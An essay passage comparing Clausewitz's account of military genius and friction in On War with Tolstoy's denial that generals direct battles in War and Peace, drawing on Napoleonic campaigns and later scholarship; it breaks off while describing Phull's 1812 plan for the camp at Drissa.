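# Clausewitz's military genius against Tolstoy's denial of command

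## Two views of what a general can do

The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) and the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy (1828–1910) disagreed about how much a commander matters. Clausewitz's *On War* (1832), one of the most studied books on the theory of war, argues that war is full of uncertainty and accident, but that a few outstanding commanders still find the right course far more often than ordinary men do. In Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (1865–69), the hero, Prince Andrei Bolkonsky, concludes that there is no such thing as a military genius. Tolstoy thought that people flatter generals because generals have power, and so credit them with results that had other causes.

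Clausewitz and Tolstoy agree about a good deal. Both had seen battle, and both describe fear, confusion and orders that go wrong. In *War, Peace, and Everything*, the historian John Lewis Gaddis (2011) compares passages from the two books and finds the pictures of battle so alike that a reader might wonder how battles ever settle anything. Gaddis writes that Clausewitz at least had an answer, military genius, and that Tolstoy had no comparable idea. This is a little unfair to Tolstoy, who thought that the willingness of ordinary soldiers to fight settles battles.

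### The two men

Clausewitz joined the Prussian army at twelve and first saw combat at thirteen. Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works* outlines his career. The French captured him in 1806, two weeks after shattering the Prussian army. When Prussia agreed in 1812 to supply a corps for Napoleon's invasion of Russia, Clausewitz and about thirty other officers resigned, and he took a Russian commission. He fought at Borodino, the great battle outside Moscow, and saw the French retreat. He then slipped behind the French lines and helped negotiate the agreement by which the Prussian corps deserted Napoleon. In 1815 he was chief of staff of a corps that, though outnumbered two to one, kept a French force from rejoining Napoleon at Waterloo.

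Most of this was staff work. Bassford warns against reading too much into that, since a Prussian staff officer had much higher standing than a British or American one. Still, Clausewitz seldom held command. The one army he led, for part of 1831, was guarding Prussia's eastern border against a cholera epidemic. He caught the disease and died that November.

Clausewitz sealed up his manuscripts the year before his death and never opened them again. His widow, Marie, edited them, and *On War* began to appear in 1832. He had been rewriting the book to fit a changed view of what wars are for, but had not got far, so Bassford calls it in effect two books, one on top of the other. Scholars usually consider the first of its eight parts the closest to finished. The chapters on genius and friction both come from that part, which is some evidence that they give his settled opinion.

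Tolstoy was born sixteen years after Napoleon's invasion of Russia. He served in the army from 1852 to 1856 and, as a young artillery officer in the Crimean War, helped defend Sevastopol against the British and French. He published the first of his sketches of the siege before it ended. The Spectator's *The Crimean War spelt the end of hymns to heroism and glory* notes that he wrote about the soldiers and left the generals out. The first part of *War and Peace* appeared in a journal in 1865 under the title *The Year 1805*, and the whole novel was not available until 1869, according to his biographer Derrick Leon. Tolstoy was therefore describing the wars of 1805 to 1812 half a century later and from other people's accounts, though he had his own memory of being under fire.

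Clausewitz served alongside the men who wrote the orders, and Tolstoy among the men who received them. This may partly explain why their theories differ, but it does not help to decide which of them was right.

### The wars of 1805 to 1815

Napoleon Bonaparte, a general who took power in France after the Revolution and made himself emperor in 1804, fought most of the other European powers over the next eleven years. Five episodes matter for the argument.

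| Year | Who fought whom | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | France against Austria and Russia | France, above all at Austerlitz |
| 1806 | France against Prussia | France, in two battles on one day, at Jena and Auerstedt. Prussia lost half its territory and population in the peace |
| 1812 | France and its allies against Russia | Russia. Neither side clearly won at Borodino; Napoleon then took Moscow, had to retreat, and lost his army |
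| 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria and others against France | The allies, who entered Paris. Napoleon abdicated |
| 1815 | Britain, Prussia and others against Napoleon, back from exile | The allies, at Waterloo |

Napoleon commanded the French throughout, winning the first two of these and losing the other three. Either his ability failed him around 1812 or something else also affected the results. This would not have troubled Clausewitz, who never claimed that talent alone decides wars.

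### Friction, moral forces, disposition, science of war

*Friction* is Clausewitz's word for the many small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he writes, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He gives the example of a traveller who sets out towards evening on the last two stages of his journey, expecting an easy ride with hired horses on a good road. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or only bad ones. Then he meets hills, a poor road and a dark night, and is glad to reach the next station and find even a miserable bed. An army meets similar difficulties on a larger scale. Fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment, or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A battalion is made up of individual men, and even the least important of them can delay it.

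In nineteenth-century military writing, *moral forces* means the psychological (not ethical) side of war: courage, confidence, the spirit of an army, and the effect of victory or defeat on people's minds. Clausewitz compares the physical forces to the wooden handle of a weapon and the moral forces to its metal blade. Tolstoy uses "the spirit of the army" more narrowly, to mean the readiness of all its men to fight and face danger.

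A *disposition* is a commander's written order before a battle, telling each unit where to go and what to do. Napoleon dictated one the day before Borodino. It gives positions for the guns, sends Prince Poniatowski's troops through a wood to get around the Russian flank, and orders General Campan's division to seize the first fortification. Tolstoy quotes it in full, goes through its four main orders, and maintains that nobody carried out, or could have carried out, any of them. The guns, for instance, were too far away for their shells to reach the Russian works until a commander on the spot moved them forward against instructions.

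Both men use *science of war* to mean a body of fixed rules from which a general could deduce the correct plan. Earlier writers had tried to build one from things they could measure, such as the number of troops, the food supply, or the angle between an army and its base. Clausewitz calls their rules unserviceable, because in war every quantity keeps changing, the enemy reacts, and moral forces affect everything. He thinks theory can educate a commander beforehand but should not accompany him to the battlefield. Tolstoy rejects the idea of such a science just as firmly. But Clausewitz concludes that more depends on talent where rules fail, while Prince Andrei concludes that without a science of war there can be no genius either.

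Tolstoy is in one respect more hopeful than Clausewitz about theory. Clausewitz says that moral forces cannot be put into numbers, while Tolstoy thinks that historians might one day quantify them and find laws. Those laws would be about armies, however, and would not help a general looking for a plan.

### What each view predicts

The *commander effect* here means the difference a particular commander makes when troops, numbers, ground and enemy stay the same. If Clausewitz is right, this effect is sometimes large, so results should change with the commander even when the armies are similar.

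Clausewitz qualifies this in ways that matter for any test. A mediocre mind may hit on the right decision once by luck, so he looks for genius in what he calls the average result, and a single brilliant victory is weak evidence of it. He also thinks that more depends on genius the higher the command, and that it is easier to write rules for fighting a battle than for making use of one. That suggests looking for the effect in whole campaigns as well as in single battles. He thinks a general's talent has most room in broken, rolling country, because in mountains the general cannot control the separate parts of his army, and on an open plain the job is fairly simple.

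Clausewitz makes a larger concession in the same chapter. He names the commander's talent, the army's military virtue and national feeling as the three chief moral powers, and he refuses to rank them. He then observes that European armies had by his time become nearly equal in discipline and training, and that their methods had converged, so commanders had no special technique left with which to surprise each other. As things stood, he thought, this gave more scope to national spirit and to an army's experience of war, and Tolstoy could have agreed with most of this argument.

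Tolstoy's position, the *denial of command*, is that generals do not direct the events credited to them. If he is right, results should follow the spirit of the troops and conditions that nobody controls, and battles should rarely go as planned. Tolstoy says the strength of an army is its mass times an unknown x, just as momentum is mass times velocity. He takes x to be the spirit of the men, whether or not a genius commands them. Suppose ten battalions beat fifteen, destroying or capturing all of them and losing four of their own. Then four of the winning battalions equaled fifteen of the losing ones, so 4x = 15y, where y is the losers' spirit. The winners' spirit was therefore 3.75 times the losers'.

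Tolstoy's ratio depends on his choice to compare losses. If he had compared the forces sent into the fight, ten against fifteen, the victory would show only that the ratio was above 1.5. A more serious problem is that x covers everything that numbers leave unexplained. Courage would raise it, but so would better rifles or a better general, and the equation gives no way to separate their effects. Tolstoy simply asserts that x is all spirit. To test this, one would want to compare the same troops under different commanders, or the same commander with different troops. One would also want evidence of the men's spirit from before the battle, because otherwise "the more spirited side won" is true by definition. Prince Andrei's prediction on the eve of Borodino that the Russians will win is not such evidence, because Tolstoy wrote it knowing how the battle had gone.

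Tolstoy applies his denial of command to campaigns as well as battles. In the autumn of 1812 the Russian army, after retreating straight back for months, turned aside in a flank march that historians admired. Tolstoy replies that an army without any leaders would have made the same movement, since it would have drifted towards the food, though this claim can't be tested.

Clausewitz also expects plans to fail, because of friction, so the failed plans that Tolstoy emphasizes are weaker evidence for Tolstoy's view than they seem. The two disagree about whether a commander can recover. Clausewitz expects a good commander to see what has changed and make a new plan, while Tolstoy, writing of Borodino, says that Napoleon was too far away to know the course of the fighting, so that his later orders failed like his earlier ones.

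Tolstoy seems to give some ground in his portrait of Mikhail Kutuzov, the Russian commander at Borodino. His Kutuzov is a wise old man who knows that orders do not decide battles. He watches the spirit of the army, and Tolstoy adds that he "guided it in as far as that was in his power". At the end of the day Kutuzov announces an attack for the morning, and as the news spreads, exhausted, wavering men take heart. Tolstoy explains that Kutuzov was only voicing what every Russian already felt. But Clausewitz describes something very similar as the heaviest part of a general's work, which is to rekindle the men's will with his own when their strength gives out. If a general can do that, he makes a difference through the army's spirit, which Tolstoy says decides battles. Tolstoy's denial of command holds in full only if the army's spirit would have been the same that night under another commander.

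A third explanation is that the side with more men and better organisation usually wins, and that these advantages matter more than genius or spirit. Organisation here means how an army recruits, trains and feeds its men and passes its orders. Tolstoy and Clausewitz both attack the claim about numbers. Tolstoy mocks the saying that big battalions are always right, and in the novel he has Prince Andrei tell a friend that success never depends on position, equipment or even numbers. Clausewitz objects to theorists who made superior numbers the sole law of war by assuming that everything else was equal. But numbers could still matter a great deal even if other things matter too.

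Clausewitz's view of organisation was closer to the third explanation than his chapter on genius suggests. According to Bassford, he took many of his basic views from his teacher Gerhard von Scharnhorst and the other Prussian reformers. They held that France owed its astonishing successes to a Revolution that had tapped the energies of the whole people, and that Prussia would have to do the same. If that explains most of France's success, French troops should have done well even when Napoleon was absent, and their advantage should have shrunk as their enemies reformed and brought more men, whoever was in command.

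Taken together, the French victories of 1805 and 1806 fit all three explanations, since France had a famous general, confident troops and a formidable army at once. Cases that lack one of these can separate the explanations, as when a French corps fights without Napoleon or Napoleon commands raw conscripts. Spirit and organisation are harder to separate, because well-fed and well-drilled men tend to be confident too. Timing helps somewhat, since an army takes years to reorganise but its spirit can collapse in an afternoon. Prince Andrei says the Russians' spirit collapsed this way at Austerlitz. By his account, French losses were almost as heavy as theirs, but the Russians told themselves early in the day that they were losing, and ran.

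## Clausewitz's account of military genius

In his chapter on genius, Clausewitz says he is neither a philosopher nor a grammarian and uses the word in its ordinary sense, to mean a very high mental capacity for some kind of work. Military genius, for him, is a combination of qualities of mind and temperament, in which one may predominate as long as none works against the others. Courage without good judgment is therefore not enough, and neither is excellent judgment in a man who panics.

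Clausewitz thought military geniuses were rare, and remarked that if every soldier needed genius, armies would be very weak. He also thought they came only from educated societies. He says that a warlike spirit is more common among what he calls uncivilised peoples, but that none of them ever produced a great general, because high command takes a trained intellect. His examples of societies that did are the Romans and the French, who were both warlike and educated. The Mongols under Genghis Khan are an obvious difficulty for this claim, but he does not discuss them there.

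### Danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance

Clausewitz derives his list of qualities from what war is like for someone who has to act in it. He identifies danger, physical exertion, uncertainty and chance, and works out what each demands.

Danger demands courage. Some men are indifferent to danger, by nature or from habit, and their courage is reliable and leaves their judgment cool. Others are brave out of pride, patriotism or enthusiasm, which can take them further but may also cloud their judgment. Clausewitz thinks the best courage combines both kinds. Exertion demands toughness of body and mind. Courage, toughness and ordinary good sense already make a man useful in war, but a good sergeant has these qualities too.

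Clausewitz reckons that three-quarters of the things on which a commander must base his actions lie in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty, so the commander needs a penetrating judgment to find the truth. Chance makes this harder because it keeps changing the facts after he has made his plan. News arrives a piece at a time, and a single report more often corrects one assumption than ruins the whole plan. That correction is enough to make him hesitate, because he now knows more but is less sure what to do, and he usually has no time to wait for the next report.

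To get through this a commander needs *coup d'oeil*, which lets him glimpse the right course, and *resolution*, which lets him follow it.

Coup d'oeil is French for "glance of the eye", and earlier military writers often meant it almost literally, as the knack of sizing up a piece of ground. Rapin (2023), in *Shrewdness, coup d’œil, and genius*, credits the French writer Jean-Charles de Folard with bringing the phrase into military language. In 1724 Folard called coup d'oeil a gift from God, but a few years later he thought everyone had it and could improve it by hunting, travelling and studying maps. Frederick the Great, king of Prussia, read Folard and wrote a section on coup d'oeil in the instructions for his generals.

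Clausewitz shifts the meaning of coup d'oeil from the eye to the mind. He uses it for the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind misses or finds only after long study. Rapin (2024), in *Clausewitzian Coup d'Oeil*, takes "truth" here to mean the right decision. On this reading, the word covers more than an accurate picture of the situation, since a general may know exactly where the enemy is and still not know what to do.

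For Clausewitz, resolution (some translators prefer "determination") is the courage to accept responsibility and act on a judgment that is still uncertain. A man who believes he has sufficient reasons for acting, even false ones, has no doubts to overcome and so is not being resolute. Mere daring is not resolution either. Resolution starts with the recognition that one has to take the risk, and this thought then rouses the feeling of courage. Resolute people fear wavering more than anything else.

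Many clever people lack resolution. Clausewitz says he knows men who see quickly to the bottom of the hardest problems and do not fear responsibility, yet cannot make up their minds, because their insight and their courage never work together. He therefore thinks resolution belongs to a strong head rather than a brilliant one. He also says that men of little intelligence can never be resolute. To the reader who knows a resolute cavalry officer who is no deep thinker, he replies that he means a particular bent of mind, not great powers of thought. This reply defends the claim but weakens it, since almost any decisive officer could then have the right bent.

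As evidence that resolution is connected with intellect, Clausewitz says he had seen many officers who were very resolute in junior posts lose that quality when promoted. They know they have to decide, but they see how serious a mistake would now be, and everything around them is new. Those who used to act on the spur of the moment become the most timid.

Clausewitz treats presence of mind as closely related to coup d'oeil and resolution. He compares it to a quick retort, which need not be clever in itself. Likewise, a solution that would be ordinary after a night's thought is impressive when a man finds it at once in sudden danger.

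### The inertia of the mass

Military writers also praise generals for energy, firmness, staunchness, and strength of mind and character. Clausewitz regards all of these as forms of willpower. Before distinguishing between them, he asks what a general's will has to work against.

Clausewitz thinks the heaviest pressure on a commander-in-chief comes through his own troops. The enemy affects him mostly indirectly. If the enemy holds out for four hours instead of two, an officer in the fighting is in danger for twice as long, but the commander-in-chief faces almost no extra danger. Casualties and his responsibility for them weigh on him more, though less than the pressure that comes through his troops, because he has to settle them only with himself.

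Clausewitz holds that a general rarely needs much force of will while his men have courage and fight willingly. The army then runs like a well-oiled machine, but it begins to resist when things become difficult. This resistance comes mainly from exhaustion and the sight of men dying, rather than from disobedience. The men's fears and wishes reach the commander through everyone who deals with him, while he struggles with the same sights himself. As one man after another loses the will to keep going, the whole "inertia of the mass" comes to rest on the commander's will, and he has to rekindle purpose and hope in the others from his own. He remains their master only if he can do this. Otherwise they drag him down with them, to a state in which people shrink from danger without shame. The burden grows with the size of the army, so a general needs more strength the higher he rises.

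Clausewitz vividly describes a commander's effect on his soldiers but is vague about how it works. A commander cannot speak to most of an army of a hundred thousand men, and an exhausted soldier may get up again because of his sergeant. Clausewitz gives a partial answer in a later chapter, when he discusses Frederick's campaign of 1760 against the Austrians. Frederick's soldiers were hungry and constantly on the march, often close under the enemy's guns. Such demands would ordinarily have broken an army's discipline, but Clausewitz thinks this army held together because the men firmly believed the king to be great and infallible. Reputation can reach soldiers who never see their general. This explanation also implies that a general wrongly believed to be great would have the same hold on his men, at least until he started losing.

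Clausewitz defines *energy*, one of the forms of willpower, as the strength of the motive behind an action. The motive he trusts most in battle is the thirst for honour and renown. He complains that the usual German words for it, *Ehrgeiz* and *Ruhmsucht*, unfairly imply greed and craving. Patriotism or revenge may move the mass of soldiers more strongly, but they do not make a leader want to achieve more than other men. He doubts there has ever been a great commander without ambition.

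Clausewitz distinguishes *firmness*, or resistance to a single blow, from *staunchness*, or resistance to repeated blows. Strong feeling may be enough for firmness, but staunchness also requires understanding, because the longer an action lasts, the more deliberate it has to be.

*Strength of mind* is the power to keep listening to reason in the middle of violent excitement. Clausewitz compares it to a compass needle that still works in a storm-tossed ship. He thinks it comes from a sense of human dignity, a feeling that balances the other passions without destroying them. He considers which of four temperaments is most likely to have it. Phlegmatic men are hard to upset, but little drives them. Lively men whose feelings stay within bounds will rush to help one unfortunate person but despair over the distress of a whole nation. Men who flare up quickly can do well in junior posts, where a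 brave charge is over in minutes, but they are less suited to a campaign that lasts a year. He prefers people who are slow to rouse but whose feelings are deep and lasting, and he compares them to red heat and the excitable men to a flame.

*Character* means holding to one's convictions. In war a man has more reason to doubt himself than in any other activity, because he always acts on guesses and new impressions keep coming. Clausewitz's maxim, the nearest thing in the chapter to practical advice, is to keep to one's first opinion when in doubt and give it up only when forced to by a clear conviction.

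A man can also cling to an opinion out of *obstinacy*, which Clausewitz distinguishes from character. The obstinate man resists better judgment because he can't bear contradiction and enjoys having his own way. Clausewitz admits that this definition gives little help in particular cases. From outside, a general who sticks to his plan for good reasons looks much like one who sticks to it out of pride, so people will be tempted to credit a general with character if he wins and call him obstinate if he loses.

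### Friction

In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, the last chapter of that book of *On War*, Clausewitz calls danger, exertion, poor information and the small difficulties described in the friction chapter, taken together, *general friction*. Genius is whatever enables a person to keep acting well despite it.

Clausewitz's traveller, delayed by a lack of good horses, gives a fair idea of how much talent can do. Talent cannot supply the horses, but a better traveller would have allowed for bad ones when he planned the day. He would have seen quickly at the station whether to go on or stop, and having decided to go on, he would not have turned back at the first dark hill.

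Clausewitz warns against relying on willpower alone. He says an iron will crushes obstacles but often crushes the military machine along with them. A traveller who whips tired horses to the next station may find them useless in the morning, and a general who treats his army this way may win a battle but leave it unfit to fight the next one.

Clausewitz also compares action in war to walking in water, where a person of ordinary powers cannot make even the simplest movement passably. Theorists who have never been in the water teach only how to walk, which everyone already knows. Experience of friction is therefore a large part of what makes a good general. But the best general is not the one whom friction impresses most, and Clausewitz notes that many experienced generals are over-anxious. Experience should give a general *tact of judgment*. A seasoned officer senses that a certain step will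 not do, just as a man of the world speaks and moves suitably without thinking about it.

Rapin argues that this tact is distinct from coup d'oeil. Most generals have some tact, which they develop through practice and which is more or less accurate. Coup d'oeil is the extraordinary form of the same intuition, and on Rapin's reading practice can bring a general closer to it but cannot produce it.

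Scholars disagree about how far Clausewitz thought anyone could overcome friction. In Andreas Herberg-Rothe's account of the dispute, Beatrice Heuser takes Clausewitz to mean that the first shot changes so much that every plan becomes useless, while Terence Holmes thinks Clausewitz gave a good deal of advice on overcoming friction. Herberg-Rothe mostly agrees with Holmes, because Clausewitz went on drafting war plans against France and Russia until the end of his life, which would have been strange if he thought them useless. But Herberg-Rothe adds that plans also fail because the enemy is trying to win and may do it better. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in the account of will, since a strong-willed general can get more out of his own exhausted troops without making a good opponent any worse.

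### Ground and policy

Clausewitz also asks for a seemingly minor quality, a *sense of locality*, which is the ability to build a correct mental map from fragments and remember it. A general has to act over country that he cannot see all at once and often cannot explore, and the defender usually knows it better. Clausewitz attributes this ability to imagination, and admits that poets may be offended to hear that a sharp gamekeeper needs their gift. He sees almost no other use for imagination in war, where he thinks it otherwise does more harm than good. Practice improves the sense of locality. Puységur, quartermaster-general to a famous French marshal, used to say that at first he always got lost when he had to fetch the password from a distance. A patrol leader needs to know the local tracks, while an army commander needs to know the roads, rivers and hills of a whole province. The commander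 has maps and a staff to help him, but he depends less on others if he has the talent himself.

The other requirement is statesmanship. A general who conducts a whole war must understand what the state wants from it and what the army can achieve. At that level, Clausewitz says, the general becomes a statesman while remaining a general. Clausewitz denies the title of genius to Charles XII, the Swedish warrior king, because Charles could not make his military ability serve any higher purpose, and to Henry IV of France, because Henry did not live long enough to use his military success to settle relations between states.

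Clausewitz's model of military genius is Frederick the Great, whose campaign of 1760 he admires for its sense of proportion. Frederick ruled a small state and wanted a secure peace that left him in possession of Silesia, a province he had taken from Austria. He attempted nothing beyond his strength and did just enough to reach his goal. Clausewitz sees nothing remarkable in the manoeuvres that critics admired, in which Frederick tried to get around the right flank of Daun, the Austrian commander, then the left, then the right again, since generals have often turned flanks. He does admire how Frederick carried out the plan. Frederick camped so close to the Austrians that eyewitnesses still called it reckless many years later. He had judged from Daun's methods, responsibilities and character that Daun would leave him alone, and he had the nerve to act on that judgment.

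Clausewitz thinks strategy takes more strength of will than fighting a battle. Events carry a commander along in battle, but in a campaign he has time to listen to objections and regret his choices. He also sees almost nothing of a campaign for himself, so his convictions are weaker. Most generals, Clausewitz says, get stuck in doubt when they ought to act. He thinks perhaps not one in a thousand men remarkable for intellect, boldness or willpower has all the qualities needed to rise above mediocrity as a general.

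Clausewitz agreed with Napoleon that many of a general's decisions would make mathematical problems worthy of Newton or Euler. But a general can estimate most of the quantities only as probabilities, and no one will calculate the answer for him in time. Elsewhere in *On War*, as Rapin notes, Clausewitz describes a "higher calculation" that a genius performs in an instant and only half consciously. Rapin takes this to be a judgment of probabilities made without arithmetic.

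### What theory is for

Clausewitz wanted generals to leave theory behind when they went to fight. He compares a complete system of rules to scaffolding meant to support the commander on every side, and argues that the commander would find himself outside it whenever he had to fall back on his own talent.

Clausewitz thinks earlier theorists were wrong to set genius aside as something above science when great generals did not fit their rules. "What genius does must be the best of all rules," he writes, and a theorist can do no better than show how and why this is so. A theorist would then study good generals much as a grammarian studies good speakers, and would correct any rule that their conduct did not fit.

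An officer can still learn a lot from theory of this kind. It sorts out the different elements of war and the probable effects of each means, so that newcomers do not have to work these out again for themselves. Clausewitz compares it to a sensible tutor, who forms a young man's mind but does not go on directing him for the rest of his life. A general must be able to decide at any moment, so his knowledge has to become part of him, whereas an architect can work out the strength of a pier from a formula he never otherwise thinks about.

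In Clausewitz's account, a commander does not need to know very much. He need not understand how to build a carriage, but he must be able to reckon how long a column of troops will take to march somewhere. He must also know the character and habits of his men and understand the affairs of the state. Clausewitz thinks this explains why men from quite different careers have sometimes done brilliantly in high command, and why the most distinguished generals have hardly ever come from the most learned officers. Some people concluded that generalship was pure natural talent. Clausewitz thinks they were nearer the truth than the pedants but exaggerated, since nobody can think without ideas, and people acquire most of their ideas, so genius is not entirely inborn.

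The modern scholars Jon Sumida and Clifford Rogers have argued over whether a Clausewitzian genius may break the rules. Rapin thinks much of the disagreement comes from the word "rules". The rules that Clausewitz says genius may laugh at are the bad ones of other theorists. He also has rules of his own, for example that a general should attack with new energy when the enemy pulls back his guns, because this is a sign that the enemy means to break off the fight. A good general will know this rule but may still let the enemy go if his purpose in the war does not require destroying them.

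### The debt to Kant

The line about genius and the best of all rules has a philosophical precedent in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which defined genius as the talent through which nature gives the rule to art. For Kant, an artist of genius does not follow a recipe and cannot explain or teach how he made his work, yet it becomes a standard for others. Kant reserved the word for artists. He considered Newton a great mind but not a genius, because Newton could show every step of his reasoning to anyone able to follow it.

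Clausewitz probably learned Kant's ideas about genius at second hand. Johann Gottfried Kiesewetter, a pupil of Kant, taught at the Berlin military academy when Clausewitz was a student there, and Herberg-Rothe says Clausewitz learned Enlightenment rationalism from him. According to Rapin, the historian Peter Paret thinks Clausewitz may have studied Kant's book himself but more certainly took the idea of genius from Kiesewetter's lectures. The French thinker Raymond Aron judged Kant's influence indirect and limited. Rapin finds it puzzling that Clausewitz did not use Kiesewetter's distinction between a *Genie* and a *Kopf* (a "head"), which would have suited his view of theory and practice perfectly. A *Genie* creates original works but cannot teach others how, while a *Kopf* makes discoveries that he can teach.

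A manuscript on the theory of art, which Clausewitz probably wrote in the early 1820s, shows how he adapted the idea. According to Rapin, it argues that an artist's creative power, which people call genius at its highest level, does not depend on theory. Theory can give this power a direction, but talent mostly manages without it. Clausewitz saw a large difference between sculpture and war, however, because a general faces a living opponent who fights back, while a sculptor works with inert marble.

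Clausewitz also differs from Kant on originality, which is a reason not to make too much of Kant's influence on him. Kant treats originality as the first mark of genius, but Clausewitz hardly values it. He says that genius in strategy shows less in new methods, which would catch the eye, than in the quiet harmony of the whole and its final success. He also expects theorists to explain what a genius did, whereas Kant thought the artist himself could not. Clausewitz does seem to have kept Kant's view that the great performance comes before the rule.

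### The limits of genius

Clausewitz ends his chapter by describing the kind of mind that comes closest to military genius, and this mind is far from the popular picture of the inspired general. He prefers searching minds to inventive ones, broad minds to specialized ones, and cool heads to fiery ones. He says these are the people one would want to trust with the safety of women and children in a war.

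Clausewitz judges a genius by average results, which leaves room for some mistakes. He is less careful in a late note on his manuscript, where, according to Rapin, he claims that great generals have always hit on the right thing by intuition and that this is what makes them great. That "always" is hard to reconcile with the standard of average results. It also conflicts with his own practice, since he found mistakes in Napoleon's campaigns and expected critics to find them in Frederick's.

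Numbers also limit what genius can achieve. Clausewitz accepted only two victories in modern European history over an enemy at least twice as numerous, both won by Frederick in 1757. He left out Narva, where Charles XII beat the Russians in 1700, partly because he hardly counted the Russians of that time as Europeans. He compared the two victories with three battles fought at slightly shorter odds.

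| Battle | Smaller army | Larger army | Odds | Result for the smaller army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuthen, 1757 | Frederick, 30,000 | 80,000 | 2.67 to 1 | Won |
| Rossbach, 1757 | Frederick, 25,000 | 50,000 | 2 to 1 | Won |
| Dresden, 1813 | Napoleon, 120,000 | 220,000 | 1.83 to 1 | Won |
| Leipzig, 1813 | Napoleon, 160,000 | 280,000 | 1.75 to 1 | Lost |
| Kolín, 1757 | Frederick, 30,000 | 50,000 | 1.67 to 1 | Lost |

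Clausewitz infers that even the most talented general will find it very difficult to beat an enemy of twice his strength. From this he concludes that in ordinary cases a large superiority in numbers, even one of less than two to one, will be enough for victory, however bad the other circumstances are.

The first conclusion is reasonable because two victories in all of modern European history are few, though Clausewitz does not count how often generals tried and failed. The second goes further than his examples support. In his list, the smaller army won the three battles with the longest odds and lost the two with the shortest. Five battles cannot show that long odds are an advantage, but they also give no sign of a threshold below two to one. Clausewitz himself warns against treating superior numbers as a necessary condition of victory.

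Clausewitz also thinks that a general's talent affects how many men he has in battle. A government usually decides the size of the army, but the general can bring superior numbers to the decisive point. To do this he must choose the point correctly, leave a small force to face one enemy while he marches against another, and sacrifice unimportant things to important ones. Clausewitz thinks that Frederick and Napoleon excelled at this, and that arithmetic about time and distance explains little of it, because it depends on reading the opponent and on nerve. So a good general will often have more men on the battlefield than a bad one would have had with the same army. A test that compares generals only at equal numbers in battle will miss that part of his contribution.

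### Is the idea circular?

Clausewitz says that people attribute genius to minds whose high qualities show in "extraordinary achievements". But if people recognise genius by extraordinary victories, genius cannot explain why a general won them. Other passages make the problem worse. Henry IV misses the title partly because he was murdered in 1610, which has no bearing on the quality of his mind. And if great generals are by definition those who always hit on the right thing, no defeat could count against the theory.

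The best reply to the objection is in Clausewitz's chapter on judging past campaigns. He says that a critic who wants to praise or blame a general should consider everything the general knew and all his motives, and leave out everything he could not have known, above all the result. He adds that nobody may condemn a decision without pointing to a better one, and that the critic should argue for the alternative.

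Clausewitz applies the method to Napoleon's famous success in July 1796. Napoleon was besieging Mantua, a fortress in northern Italy, when an Austrian army came to relieve it in separate columns. He abandoned the siege, losing his heavy guns, and beat the columns one after another. Clausewitz heard only admiration for this decision, but the fortress had been close to falling and then held out for another six months. In the time of Louis XIV, besieging armies had often dug in around a fortress and faced the relieving force from behind their own lines. This practice had gone out of fashion, and Clausewitz could find no evidence that Napoleon or any critic had even considered it. He thought that 40,000 of the best infantry in the world, behind strong lines, had little to fear from 50,000 Austrians. In his view Napoleon had chosen a likely but rather empty victory over one that was perhaps less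 certain but far more useful.

Whether or not Clausewitz was right about Mantua, he faulted a decision that led to brilliant victories, which would be impossible if "genius" simply meant winning. He also does not withdraw the title from generals who lose. Frederick lost at Kolín and Napoleon at Leipzig, but Clausewitz still uses both as his examples of the greatest generals.

The method also requires a critic to state whose knowledge he is using. In 1797 Napoleon advanced from Italy towards Austria, expecting French armies on the Rhine to advance as well. Clausewitz thinks Napoleon was right, given what he knew. The government in Paris could see that the Rhine armies would not be ready for six weeks, which gave the Austrians time to send troops from the Rhine against him. To the government, the advance looked extremely hazardous. A critic who also knows that there were no Austrian reserves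 in front of Vienna will judge it differently again.

But Clausewitz admits that nobody can carry the method through completely. Generals conceal or forget their motives, or misrepresent them in their memoirs. The critic cannot forget the outcome, and knowing it makes him overestimate how likely the general should have thought it. Psychologists now call this hindsight bias. Clausewitz adds that when a general is more talented than the critic, the critic can recognise how much was due to genius only from the results. In some cases Clausewitz himself bases a verdict on the outcome alone, as when he says that Napoleon judged his opponents correctly in 1805, 1807 and 1809 and wrongly in 1812.

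Clausewitz explains why people find such verdicts satisfying. They enjoy supposing that a fine, invisible thread connects a general's good luck with his genius, and they enjoy it more if he keeps winning. Tolstoy could have used this to describe how people come to believe in genius that isn't there. Clausewitz treats the feeling more kindly, as a reasonable response to something the critic cannot see.

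The circularity is real, but it affects how people recognise genius more than what the word means. People judge runners' speed by their times, and speed is still a meaningful idea because a runner's past times predict later ones. Clausewitz's average result could work the same way if a general's record in some battles predicted his record in others. Without that check, impressive records could be due to luck alone. If a hundred generals each fought five even battles and a coin decided every one, about three would win all five.

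Clausewitz's remarks on promotion make the check harder to carry out. If officers often lose their resolution when they reach a higher post, then a man's record as a colonel is weak evidence of how he will command an army. The check has to use his record in supreme command, and few generals have held it long enough for an average to be meaningful.

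## Tolstoy's portraits of the German theorists, Clausewitz among them

Tolstoy attacks the German theorists mainly through character portraits. The fullest in *War and Peace* is of Pfuel, his version of Karl Ludwig von Phull, the Prussian adviser to Tsar Alexander I. The briefest is of Clausewitz, who appears for a few lines, riding past a shed on the evening before Borodino. The real Clausewitz worked for the real Phull in the summer of 1812 and later described him at length, so readers can compare the satire with a firsthand account.

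### The camp at Drissa

Phull was one of the three chiefs of the Prussian staff in 1806 and joined the Russians after that year's defeat. They made him a lieutenant-general, although he saw no action with them, and he taught the tsar the art of war for several years. In *The Russian Campaign of 1812* (2017), a modern edition of his account of the war, Clausewitz explains the problem that Phull had to solve for the tsar. The Russians had 180,000 men on the western frontier by the highest estimate, and Napoleon was bringing at least 350,000. The tsar was paying 600,000 men, a figure that Clausewitz at first took for sarcasm, but only about 400,000 regular soldiers existed, and fewer than half of those could face Napoleon at the start.

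Phull planned for the Russians to retreat before fighting. The first army, under General Barclay de Tolly, would withdraw to a fortified camp at Drissa, on the river Dvina, where it would find reinforcements and a large store of food. If the French followed, the second army, under Prince Bagration, would attack their right flank and rear. A third army would stay in the south to hold off the Austrians. The tsar liked the plan partly because it reminded him of Portugal, where Wellington's army had recently stayed behind fortified lines near Lisbon until the French ran short of food. Phull oversaw the fortification of the camp months in advance, according to Wikiwand's *Karl Ludwig von Phull*.

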